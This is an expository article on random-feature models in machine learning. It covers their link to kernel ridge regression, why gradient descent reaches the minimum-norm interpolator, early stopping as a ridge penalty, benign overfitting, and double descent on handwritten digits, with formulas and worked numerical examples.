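# Random-feature models: ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation between linear regression and wide neural networks

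## What a random-feature model is

A random-feature model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. A neural network computes an output from an input, such as the pixels of an image, by passing it through layers of simple units, and training normally adjusts the numerical weights in every layer. Training a random-feature model adjusts only the output weights, so it reduces to linear regression, which has an exact formula for its solution. Engineers first used the model to speed up large computations. Theorists now study it because they can calculate its prediction error exactly, and because it behaves in some respects like fully trained networks, which are much harder to analyse.

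### The model as linear regression

Let the input x be a list of d numbers. The model's prediction is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Each wᵢ is a vector of d random numbers, typically Gaussian, and wᵢ·x is its inner product with the input. The activation function σ is fixed and nonlinear. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each σ(wᵢ·x) is a random feature of x, and the number of features, N, is the width of the model. The wᵢ don't depend on the data and stay fixed once drawn. Only the output weights aᵢ need fitting, and the prediction is linear in them, although it is nonlinear in x.

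The training data consist of n examples, each with an input xⱼ and a label yⱼ. The n × N matrix Φ contains the value of every feature on every example, with σ(wᵢ·xⱼ) in row j and column i. The predictions on the training set are Φa, as in a linear regression of y on N measured variables.

The usual assumption about the labels is yⱼ = f\*(xⱼ) + εⱼ, where f\* is the target function and εⱼ is random noise with mean zero and variance τ². The training error is the average squared gap between predictions and labels on the n examples. The test error is the expected squared gap on a new input. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, measure this gap from the target f\*. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, measure it from a noisy label, which adds τ² to the test error.

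Ridge regression chooses the output weights that minimise

‖y − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖².

The first term is the squared training error, and the second is the ridge penalty, a cost on the sum of squared weights. The penalty discourages the very large weights that a fit to noise tends to need. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (ΦᵀΦ + λI)a = Φᵀy, and hence

a = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy.

When N is greater than n, this solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as λ shrinks to zero. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Values of λ are not directly comparable across papers, because some papers divide the features by √N and some divide the training error by n.

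### Why the width is free

Three sizes describe the problem: the width N, the number of examples n and the input dimension d. Plain linear regression has only n and d, because it has one weight per input coordinate. Adding weights therefore means adding input variables, which changes the data as well as the model. Mei and Montanari give this as a reason to prefer random features, which separate the effect of adding parameters from the effect of adding input dimensions. With 1,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 1,000 and d is 784, but N can be 50 or 50,000 without changing the images.

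This freedom depends on the activation function. If σ(u) = u, every feature is a weighted sum of the same d coordinates, so Φ has rank at most d however many columns it has. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) deliberately accepts this restriction, using a linear activation to isolate the effect of mixing two kinds of data in the training set. With a nonlinear activation, the rank of Φ normally keeps growing until N reaches n. This width is called the interpolation threshold, and it is where the model can first fit every label exactly.

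Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, show that for high-dimensional inputs, the number of features N limits the model when N is far below the number of examples n, because even the best output weights cannot reproduce the target. When N is far above n, the number of examples limits the model, and adding features makes almost no difference.

### The kernel behind the features

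Ridge regression on random features is also a kernel method. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and here it is the average product of their features:

K̂(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′).

To see where it enters, note that (ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ and Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI) are the same matrix. The ridge solution can therefore also take the form a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The n-by-n matrix ΦΦᵀ contains the products of features for every pair of training examples, which is N times the kernel K̂ on those pairs. Substituting this into f(x) gives

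f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ K̂(x, xⱼ), where c = (K̂ + (λ/N)I)⁻¹y.

The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs. This is the standard formula for kernel ridge regression with ridge λ/N, except that K̂ is random because it depends on the draw of the first layer.

K̂ is an average of N independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expectation K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)] as N grows with the data fixed, with typical deviations of order 1/√N. If λ grows in proportion to N, the predictions also converge to those of kernel ridge regression with the fixed kernel K. In this kernel limit, the predictions no longer depend on the particular draw of the first layer.

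Cosine features give the Gaussian kernel. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht used features of the form √2·cos(w·x + b), with Gaussian w and a random shift b between 0 and 2π. The product of a feature's values at x and x′ equals cos(w·(x − x′)) + cos(w·(x + x′) + 2b). Averaging over b removes the second term, and averaging the first over w gives the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), which depends only on the distance between the inputs. For a variant that uses both the cosine and the sine of each w·x, Rahimi and Recht show that the average over D random directions differs from the kernel by ε or more at a given pair of points with probability at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2). With 1,000 directions, an error of 0.1 or more has a probability of at most 1.4%.

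ReLU features lead to a kernel that depends on angles. If θ is the angle between x and x′ and the weights are standard Gaussian, the average is

K(x, x′) = (1/2π) ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

Cho and Saul derived this formula in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, with an extra factor of 2 in their definition. For inputs of length one, the similarity falls from 0.5 for identical inputs to about 0.16 for perpendicular inputs and zero for opposite inputs. Unlike the Gaussian kernel, this kernel has no length scale to tune.

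### What a finite width adds

At finite width, the random draw of the first layer adds error, which is usually described in terms of bias and variance. If one repeats the fit many times with fresh random draws, the average test error is the sum of the error of the average prediction (the squared bias) and the average squared distance of the individual predictions from that average (the variance).

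In *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020), Jacot, Simsek and colleagues illustrate this with four points on a sine curve. They held the points fixed and drew ten sets of features for each setting. With fewer than four features, the fitted curves missed the points. With exactly four and no ridge, every curve passed through all the points but swung wildly between them, and adding a small ridge reduced the swings. With many features, the ten curves nearly coincided.

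Whether the error peak at N = n counts as bias or variance depends on which random draws are averaged over. Mei and Montanari redraw only the label noise, so for noiseless labels their variance is zero and the whole error counts as bias, including a large peak at N = n. Jacot and colleagues redraw the first layer and keep the data fixed, and they count the excess error at that width as variance. They prove that, for Gaussian features with N ≥ n and vanishing ridge, the average prediction is exactly that of the kernel limit, which does not depend on N.

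With a positive ridge, a finite width also shifts the average prediction. Jacot and colleagues show that it is close to kernel ridge regression with a larger ridge. Write μ for λ/N and s₁, …, sₙ for the eigenvalues of the average kernel on the training set, which say how strongly the kernel favours each of n independent patterns in the data. The larger ridge μ̃ solves

μ̃ = μ + (μ̃/N) Σⱼ sⱼ/(μ̃ + sⱼ).

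For 100 examples with all eigenvalues equal to 1 and μ = 0.1, this gives an effective ridge of 0.37 at N = 100, 0.17 at N = 200 and 0.11 at N = 1,000. On average, a narrow model therefore behaves like a wide one with a heavier penalty. The proof assumes that the features are Gaussian random functions, so it does not cover ReLU features. In an experiment on 100 handwritten digits, the predicted and measured test errors agreed almost perfectly.

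The average error depends on the fluctuations of K̂ as well as its average, because the prediction depends nonlinearly on K̂ through its inverse. In *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, Kim (2026) calculates the leading correction from these fluctuations, which shrinks like 1/N for fixed data and a fixed positive λ/N. This approximation fails when the ridge is too small relative to the fluctuations, so the kernel limit can be inaccurate even at large width.

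### From a cheap kernel to a model of large networks

When Rahimi and Recht proposed random features in 2007, the aim was speed. Kernel ridge regression needs the full n-by-n kernel matrix, and as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, set out, its memory use grows as n² and its running time as n³. Regression on N features needs memory of order nN and time of order nN², a large saving when N is well below n. On a census dataset with 18,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht used 500 random directions and finished in 36 seconds with a 5% error, against 13 minutes and 9% for an exact kernel machine. The shortcut did not always work so well. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, 5,000 directions cut the time from 44 hours to 71 minutes, but the error rose from 2.2% to 11.6%. (A different kind of random feature, based on random grids, matched the exact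 method there.)

Interest in the opposite case, N above n, grew out of an experiment on trained networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The results below come from training without weight penalties or artificially varied copies of the images.

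| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | 1,209,866 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the networks had memorised the random labels and learned nothing from them that carried over to new images. Classical theory explains good prediction by the simplicity of the model class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that simplicity in this sense cannot explain why these networks predict well on true labels, because a simple class could not fit random labels and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks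 still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, so the networks were learning from the remaining signal while memorising the noise.

The same paper also showed that a simpler model can classify images fairly well without trained filters. Zhang and colleagues passed the CIFAR10 images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters and fitted only a linear model on top. The test error was 17% with no penalty and 15% with a ridge penalty, compared with about 14% for the fully trained Inception network in the table. Much of this accuracy comes from the convolutional design, since a Gaussian kernel applied directly to the pixels had an error of 46%.

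Others then found the puzzle in kernel methods generally. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018) reports that kernel machines fitted exactly to the training data predicted well on six real and two synthetic datasets, even when many labels were corrupted, and argues that theorists should understand these shallow methods first. Unlike kernel machines, random-feature models have an adjustable width. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) treats random Fourier features (the cosine features above, in complex form) as two-layer networks with a fixed first layer, and tracks their test error as N increases from below n to above it.

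The random-feature model is limited as a guide to deep learning. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) calls it "fundamentally limited" because its first layer cannot adapt to the target. Trained networks in general change their features as they learn, although very wide ones can also behave like linear models with a fixed kernel, the tangent kernel. This difference makes comparing the two informative. If a behaviour of trained networks also occurs with a frozen first layer, learned features are not necessary for it, though they may still contribute to it in practice. If the behaviour disappears, learned features become a likely cause.

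## Linear regression with more weights than data

When a model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit the data exactly. These can give very different predictions on new inputs, so the test error depends on which one the training method reaches. If the model is linear in its weights, as a random-feature model is, gradient descent on the squared error starting from zero weights reaches the minimum-norm interpolator.

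### Why gradient descent finds the smallest exact fit

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For the squared error ‖y − Φa‖², each step is

a ← a + ηΦᵀ(y − Φa),

where η is the step size. The vector y − Φa contains the current error on each of the n examples. Multiplying it by Φᵀ adds up the rows of Φ, with each row weighted by the error on its example. Every step is therefore a combination of the rows of Φ, and so are the weights after any number of steps from zero.

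When N > n, the weights can also move in some directions without changing any training prediction. These directions are the vectors u with Φu = 0, which form the null space of Φ. Each such u is perpendicular to every row of Φ, and therefore to any combination of rows. Gradient descent updates are combinations of rows, so they never move the weights in a null-space direction.

Gradient descent also drives the training error to zero. One step turns the error vector r = y − Φa into (I − ηΦΦᵀ)r. If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, all eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ are positive. With η no larger than one over the largest eigenvalue, each step multiplies the component of r along every eigenvector by a factor of at least 0 and less than 1. The errors therefore shrink geometrically, and the weights converge to a vector â that fits every label and is a combination of the rows of Φ. Any other exact fit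 has the form â + u, where u is a nonzero vector in the null space of Φ. Since â and u are perpendicular, ‖â + u‖² = ‖â‖² + ‖u‖², so every other exact fit has a larger sum of squared weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues give a short version of this proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019).

The same reasoning applies when gradient descent starts at some other vector a₀. Each step still adds only a combination of rows, so the final weights keep the null-space part of a₀ and don't depend on the rest. They equal the minimum-norm interpolator plus that null-space part, which makes them the exact fit closest to a₀. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the result to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of the examples. The result still holds because the gradient for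 each example is a multiple of one row. Momentum doesn't change the end point either when the weights start at zero.

Other training algorithms can reach a different exact fit. Adam, a widely used method, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps are not generally combinations of the rows. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that in various settings Adam tends to reach the exact fit whose largest absolute weight is smallest.

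### An example with three neurons

Suppose a model has three ReLU neurons with first-layer weights (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and two training inputs, (1,0) with label 1 and (0,1) with label 2. The features of the first input are (1,0,1) and those of the second are (0,1,1). The output weights (a₁, a₂, a₃) fit the data exactly when a₁ + a₃ = 1 and a₂ + a₃ = 2, so the exact fits are the vectors (1 − c, 2 − c, c) for any number c. The sum of squares is smallest at c = 1, so the minimum-norm fit is (0,1,1).

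Gradient descent from zero with η = 1/3 moves first to (1/3, 2/3, 1), then to (2/9, 7/9, 1) and (4/27, 23/27, 1). The first weight keeps shrinking by a third at each step, and the weights approach (0, 1, 1).

The null space consists of the multiples of (1,1,−1). The starting point (3,3,−3) is in the null space, so the initial predictions on both training inputs are zero, just as they are when the weights start at zero. Gradient descent then takes the same steps as it does from zero and ends at (3,4,−2), which also fits both labels.

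The two solutions give different predictions at a new input such as (1,−1). Its features are (1,0,0), so the prediction is the first weight. The table also includes ridge regression with λ = 1 and the only exact fit whose prediction at this input matches y = x₁ + 2x₂, the linear rule used to generate the labels.

| Solution | Weights | Sum of squares | Training predictions | Prediction at (1,−1) |
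|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (3,3,−3) | (3, 4, −2) | 29 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1/8, 5/8, 3/4) | 0.97 | 0.875, 1.375 | 0.125 |
| Exact fit matching the linear rule | (−1, 0, 2) | 5 | 1, 2 | −1 |

The minimum-norm interpolator is closer to the linear rule's answer than the fit from the distant start, but it is still wrong. Small weights help when the target needs only small weights on the available features, but here the correct answer needs weights whose squares sum to 5.

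### The cost of a nonzero start

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the null-space directions a "frozen subspace" because no learning occurs there. They conclude that a low test error in high dimensions requires small initial weights. This requirement becomes more important as width grows. If the rows of Φ point in independent, uniformly random directions, on average a fraction 1 − n/N of the squared length of a₀ lies in the null space and survives training. This fraction is half at N = 2n and 90% at N = 10n. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports that the test error of linear networks grew with the scale of the initial weights under ordinary gradient descent, and that an algorithm that shrinks the frozen part removed this dependence.

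Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, tested the role of small weights directly. They fitted random ReLU features to 3,000 images of handwritten digits and replaced the ridge penalty λ‖a‖² with λ‖a − p‖², where p is a random point at distance R from zero. With λ = 10⁻⁸, the penalty barely affects how well a wide model fits the training data. It mainly selects the exact fit nearest to p, where gradient descent from p would also end. At R = 0, the test error fell again beyond the interpolation threshold. As R grew, the error beyond the threshold rose steadily and the second descent disappeared.

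They conclude from this that test error improves beyond the threshold only because the fitting procedure prefers small weights. The experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because p had no relation to the digits. In linear regression, the effect of p on test error depends on its distance from the true weights, and a p close to them would reduce the error even if it made the fitted weights larger. A random p is almost always farther from the true weights than zero is.

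The initial weights can also matter when the first layer is trained. In the network experiments of *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, while networks above it started from random weights. Sa-Couto and colleagues repeated the procedure on a small set of digit images. When they changed the width at which random starts began, the drop in test error moved with it. When they reused weights at every width, there was no second descent. They attribute this to training time as well as initial weights, because a network that inherits trained weights has in effect trained for much longer.

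### Why early stopping acts like a ridge penalty

Stopping gradient descent before it reaches an exact fit has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge penalty. The eigenvectors of ΦΦᵀ are patterns across the training examples, and any set of labels is a weighted sum of these patterns. Each gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue s by 1 − ηs. Starting from zero, k small steps therefore fit a share of about 1 − e^(−ts) of that pattern, where t = ηk is the training time. Ridge regression with penalty λ fits a share s/(s + λ).

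With λ = 1/t the two shares are close. When ts = 0.1 they are 0.095 for early stopping and 0.091 for ridge, and when ts = 1 they are 0.63 and 0.50. Both methods mostly leave out the patterns with small eigenvalues. Fitting one unit of a pattern with eigenvalue s requires weights whose squares sum to 1/s, so leaving these patterns out keeps the weights small. It also excludes much of the noise. In the three-neuron example, where the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, stopping at t = 1 gives weights of about (0.16, 0.79, 0.95), and ridge with λ = 1 gives (0.125, 0.625, 0.75).

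*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves bounds for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For any feature matrix and stopping time t, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The same bound holds for the test error averaged over true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. When both methods are optimally tuned, the error of early stopping is at most 1.22 times that of ridge.

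They also show that early stopping gives the exact solution of a penalised regression in which a direction with eigenvalue s has penalty s/(e^(ts) − 1). This penalty is close to 1/t, the ordinary ridge value, for weak directions and almost zero for strong ones. It shrinks in every direction as training continues. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this known penalty to test a method that estimates hidden penalties in trained networks.

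In strong directions, early stopping can fit the pattern much more closely than ridge. At ts = 10, gradient descent misses less than 0.01% of the pattern, while ridge misses 9%. Ridge can recover more of a strong signal only with a smaller λ, which adds more noise from the weak directions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that the error of early-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge, as long as the labels follow a linear rule plus noise and the inputs meet certain regularity conditions. Ridge has no such guarantee, because on some problems its error is larger than that of early-stopped gradient descent by a power of n, even with the best penalty. Wu and colleagues also construct problems on which optimally stopped gradient descent has a larger error than a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, again by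 a power of n.

The same eigenvalues determine how quickly the model trains. A pattern with a very small s takes a time of order 1/s to fit, so a model near the interpolation threshold can remain far from its minimum-norm interpolator for any realistic training time.

### The exact error for independent Gaussian inputs

In one case the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator has a simple formula. Let the features be the d input coordinates themselves, so that N = d, and let them be independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The labels are y = β·x + ε, where the true weights β have a sum of squares of 1 and the noise has variance τ². Write g for d/n. Hastie and colleagues show that as n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, the test error, measured from the target, approaches

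τ²·g/(1 − g) for g < 1, and (1 − 1/g) + τ²/(g − 1) for g > 1.

Below the threshold, ordinary least squares recovers β on average, and all of the error comes from noise. Above it, the fitted weights are a combination of the n input vectors, which span a random n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional weight space. On average, this subspace contains a share n/d of the squared length of β. The fit misses the rest, which gives the term 1 − 1/g. The second term comes from fitting the noise. It falls as g increases because, with more weights, a smaller weight vector can fit the same noise.

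The table gives the values for τ² = 0.25, a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. The last column uses the ridge formula from Ali and colleagues with the best penalty for this problem, λ = τ²d.

| d/n | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Test error | Sum of squared weights | Test error with best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 | 0.43 |
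| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Between g = 0.8 and g = 1.33, the unpenalised fit has an error above 1, which is worse than always predicting zero. Its error reaches a local minimum at g = 2, then rises towards 1 as the signal is spread over more input dimensions. For a signal-to-noise ratio ρ, this minimum is at g = √ρ/(√ρ − 1). If ρ is 1 or less, there is no such minimum, and every exact fit above the threshold is worse than predicting zero. The best ridge penalty removes the peak and, in this model, gives a lower error than the unpenalised fit at every value of g and every noise level.

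The formula also gives the error when gradient descent starts from a nonzero a₀. The fit then misses a share 1 − 1/g of β − a₀, instead of the same share of β. If a₀ is random with a sum of squares of 1, the missed-signal term doubles on average, and the error at g = 2 rises from 0.75 to 1.25.

### Why the error peaks at d = n

Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with one row per example. Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues s of XXᵀ, and above the threshold the fit divides each noise pattern by the corresponding singular value. Because the inputs have equal variance in all directions, the noise term in the test error is τ² times the sum of 1/s over all n eigenvalues, so a single eigenvalue near zero is enough to make the term very large. For large Gaussian matrices, the smallest eigenvalue is close to n(√g − 1)². It grows about 70-fold, from 0.0024n to 0.17n, as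 g increases from 1.1 to 2.

Small eigenvalues arise when one example's input lies close to the span of the others. The shortest weight change that shifts the prediction on that example by 1, while leaving the other predictions unchanged, is along the part of its input perpendicular to the other n − 1 inputs. If that part has length h, the weight change has length 1/h, so fitting the noise in the example's label adds τ²/h² to the expected test error. At d = n, only one direction is perpendicular to the other inputs, so h is the absolute value of a single Gaussian number. It is below 0.1 about 8% of the time, and each such case adds more than 100τ². With many more dimensions than examples, h is reliably large.

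This argument gives an exact result for finite n and d. The squared length h² is a sum of d − n + 1 squared Gaussian numbers, and its reciprocal averages 1/(d − n − 1). Summing over the n examples gives a noise error of τ²n/(d − n − 1). Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive this formula and show that the expected error is infinite when d is n − 1, n or n + 1. With 100 examples, 110 inputs and the noise level in the table, the expected error is 2.87, above the limiting value of 2.59.

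The location of the peak does not depend on Gaussian inputs. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) shows that as columns are added to any feature matrix, its smallest singular value cannot rise until there are n columns and cannot fall afterwards. Up to n columns, this value is the minimum of ‖Φu‖ over vectors u of length 1. An extra column allows more choices of u, so the minimum cannot rise. Beyond n columns, it is the minimum of ‖Φᵀv‖ over vectors v of length 1 with n entries. An extra column φ adds (φ·v)² to ‖Φᵀv‖², so the minimum cannot fall. The result also applies to random features, and random Fourier features fitted to handwritten digits do produce a peak near N = n. It doesn't predict the height of the peak, which depends on how close the smallest singular value comes to zero and on how much of the labels lies along the weak patterns.

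### When fitting noise does little harm

In the Gaussian model, fitting the labels exactly always leaves the test error above the best possible value. At d/n = 10 the noise adds only 0.03 to the error, but the model has lost 90% of the signal. Because all directions have the same variance, the dimensions that absorb the noise also absorb the signal. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out which patterns of variance avoid this. They call an exact fit to noisy data benign if its test error still approaches the best possible value as n grows.

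Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with ten input coordinates of variance 1 that determine the target and 100,000 irrelevant coordinates of variance 0.001. The matrix XXᵀ is the sum of one part from the ten strong coordinates and another from the weak ones. In the weak part, the diagonal entries are close to 100,000 × 0.001 = 100. The off-diagonal entries are sums of many small terms with random signs, and are typically about 0.3 in magnitude. The weak part is therefore roughly 100 times the identity matrix, which is what a ridge penalty of 100 would add to the strong part. In effect, the minimum-norm interpolator performs ridge regression on the ten strong coordinates without an explicit penalty.

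This penalty is small compared with the strong coordinates' eigenvalues, which are around 1,000. It shrinks their weights by about 9%, which adds an error of less than 1% of the signal power. The 100,000 weak weights fit the remaining errors on the training labels, which are mostly noise. On a new input, the contributions of these weights have random signs and largely cancel, leaving an error of about (1,000/100,000)τ², or 0.01τ². Noise in the ten strong weights adds another 0.01τ². With a signal power of 1 and τ² = 0.25, the total error is about 0.013, even though the model fits every noisy label exactly.

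The general theorem uses two measures of how many weak directions there are. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and let

r_k = (Σ vᵢ)/v_(k+1) and R_k = (Σ vᵢ)²/(Σ vᵢ²), with sums over i > k.

If all directions after the first k have the same variance, both quantities equal the number of those directions. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. The theorem divides the directions at k\*, the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the error from noise lies between constant multiples of

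τ²(k\*/n + n/R_k\*),

provided that k\* is below a constant fraction of n. If it is not, the expected error is at least a constant multiple of τ².

For a benign fit, both terms must vanish, and r₀/n must also approach zero so that the effective penalty does not shrink the signal too much. In the example, k\* is 10, R_k\* is 100,000 and r₀ is 110. With equal variances, r₀ equals d, which is larger than n above the threshold, so the Gaussian model in the table fails the condition on r₀/n.

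These requirements conflict because there must be enough weak directions to absorb the noise, but their total variance must stay small. For a fixed infinite sequence of variances, hardly any rate of decay satisfies both. If v_k falls like k^(−α) with α > 1, then r_k is roughly k/(α − 1), so the dividing point k\* is proportional to n and the noise term never vanishes. If α is 1 or less, the total variance is infinite. The only benign cases in the family that Bartlett and colleagues examine have α = 1 with an extra logarithmic factor that is just enough to make the total finite. Benign fits are much easier to obtain when the dimension is finite and grows faster than n. Even exponentially decaying variances then allow a benign fit if every input coordinate also has a little independent noise.

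The part of the target in the weak directions must also contribute almost nothing to the labels. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) lists this requirement among the necessary and sufficient conditions from later work. If the target in the example had depended on the 100,000 weak coordinates, the model would have treated that part of it much like noise.

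Two papers from autumn 2026 examine whether the result still holds when "smallest" is defined differently, as it is for some training algorithms. Adamczak and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for it to hold for exact fits that minimise the sum of |aᵢ|^q, for any finite q above 1. Barzilai and Shamir cover a wide class of norms and inputs that need not be Gaussian. For the ordinary sum of squares, with few strong coordinates and weak ones of equal variance, their conditions reduce to requiring that n be far above the total variance of the weak coordinates and far below the number of weak coordinates.

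The exception is q = 1, the sum of absolute values, which statisticians use to favour solutions with few nonzero weights. For Gaussian inputs and a target with few nonzero weights, the error of this fit shrinks in proportion to τ²/log(d/n). *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) gives a new proof of this known rate. Barzilai and Shamir show that the error may not shrink this way if each coordinate is instead plus or minus a constant. With exponentially many coordinates, every combination of signs across the training examples appears in some coordinate. The fit then minimises the largest error left by the strong coordinates, whereas with Gaussian inputs it would minimise the average squared error. A few extreme noise values can determine the largest error, and for a suitable noise distribution the test error exceeds τ²(log n)/9 with probability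 at least 1/5.

None of these theorems applies directly to random features. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the regression inputs are a linear transformation of independent random variables, and the theorems in the two 2026 papers require comparable conditions. N random features are all functions of the same d inputs, so when N > d they depend on one another even if they are uncorrelated.

### What linear regression leaves out

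The linear model has one weight per input coordinate, so raising d/n from 0.5 to 2 with 100 examples spreads the same signal over 200 coordinates instead of 50. The rising error at large d/n therefore reflects a harder problem as well as a larger model. Mei and Montanari point out another limitation of the linear model, that its peak comes entirely from label noise. If τ² is zero, the formulas give zero error up to the threshold and a smooth rise after it, whereas ReLU features on a high-dimensional sphere produce a peak even with noiseless labels.

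The linear model also has its lowest error below the threshold, unlike the large networks that motivated the theory. In the Gaussian formula, the error approaches zero as d/n does. The lowest error can occur above the threshold if the model uses only some of the relevant inputs. Belkin and colleagues consider a model fit to 40 examples using a random subset of p of the 100 relevant variables, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25. The expected error, measured against noisy labels, is 1.04 with no variables and rises until p is close to 40. It then falls to its lowest value, 0.67, when the model includes all 100 variables.

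The result depends on choosing the variables at random. If their importance declines as 1/j², where j is a variable's rank, and one adds the most important first, the same formula gives an error of about 0.12 with 14 variables and more than five times that with all 100. More weights than data help here only if one cannot tell which variables matter. Mei and Montanari call such assumptions about missing inputs "ad hoc".

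Hastie and colleagues also study a linear model that is closer to random features. A small number of hidden variables determine the target, and each feature is a noisy linear measurement of them. Adding a feter therefore provides more information about the hidden variables without changing the target. For natural parameter choices, the test error falls throughout the range above the threshold, and the best ridge penalty is zero when there are many more features than examples. This model can fit every label exactly because each measurement has independent noise. Random features have no such noise, so the nonlinear activation has to make the exact fit possible.

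## Random Fourier features on handwritten digits

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal used random features to follow the test error on a fixed dataset of handwritten digits from far below the interpolation threshold to far above it. As the width grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak at the threshold, and fell again. They named this pattern double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Opper some three decades earlier.

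### The experiment

The training set contained 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1. The model has ten outputs, one per digit, and the label is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. All outputs share a random first layer, and the loss is the sum of their squared errors.

Each feature is a complex wave exp(i v·x), with real part cos(v·x) and imaginary part sin(v·x). The entries of v are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1/5, which corresponds to a Gaussian kernel with length scale 5. The output weights are also complex, so each one counts as two real parameters. But an exact fit must also meet two real conditions per example, because the real part of the output must equal the label and the imaginary part must be zero. The threshold is therefore still at N = n, or 10,000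 features.

The authors fitted the weights by ordinary least squares up to the threshold and used the minimum-norm interpolator, with no ridge penalty, beyond it. They ran each width once, because the results varied little between runs.

The training error fell as the number of features N grew, and reached zero at N = 10,000. The test error first fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000, where the model classified digits no better than guessing. Beyond that width it fell quickly and ended below its earlier minimum. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 and then declined. The kernel machine, which is the minimum-norm exact fit in the kernel limit, had a lower test error than the model at any finite width.

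The same paper reports similar curves for small colour photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts, and for ReLU features on two of the image datasets. Liu and colleagues also found double descent on MNIST and on a small sonar dataset.

Earlier users of random features wanted to save computation, so they had little reason to try such widths. Some statistical analyses recommended a width proportional to √n·log n, which is about 920 for 10,000 examples if the constant is 1. Even if they had tried them, ridge penalties and early stopping, both common in practice, would have flattened the peak.

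### Why the norm falls beyond the threshold

Every model beyond the threshold fits the training labels exactly, so training error cannot explain why some predict better than others. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal propose the norm as the explanation. When a model gains a feature, all its earlier exact fits remain available, with zero weight on the new feature, and new exact fits appear, so the smallest norm among them cannot rise. They argue that a smaller norm means a smoother function, and that smooth functions suit digits and many other real datasets.

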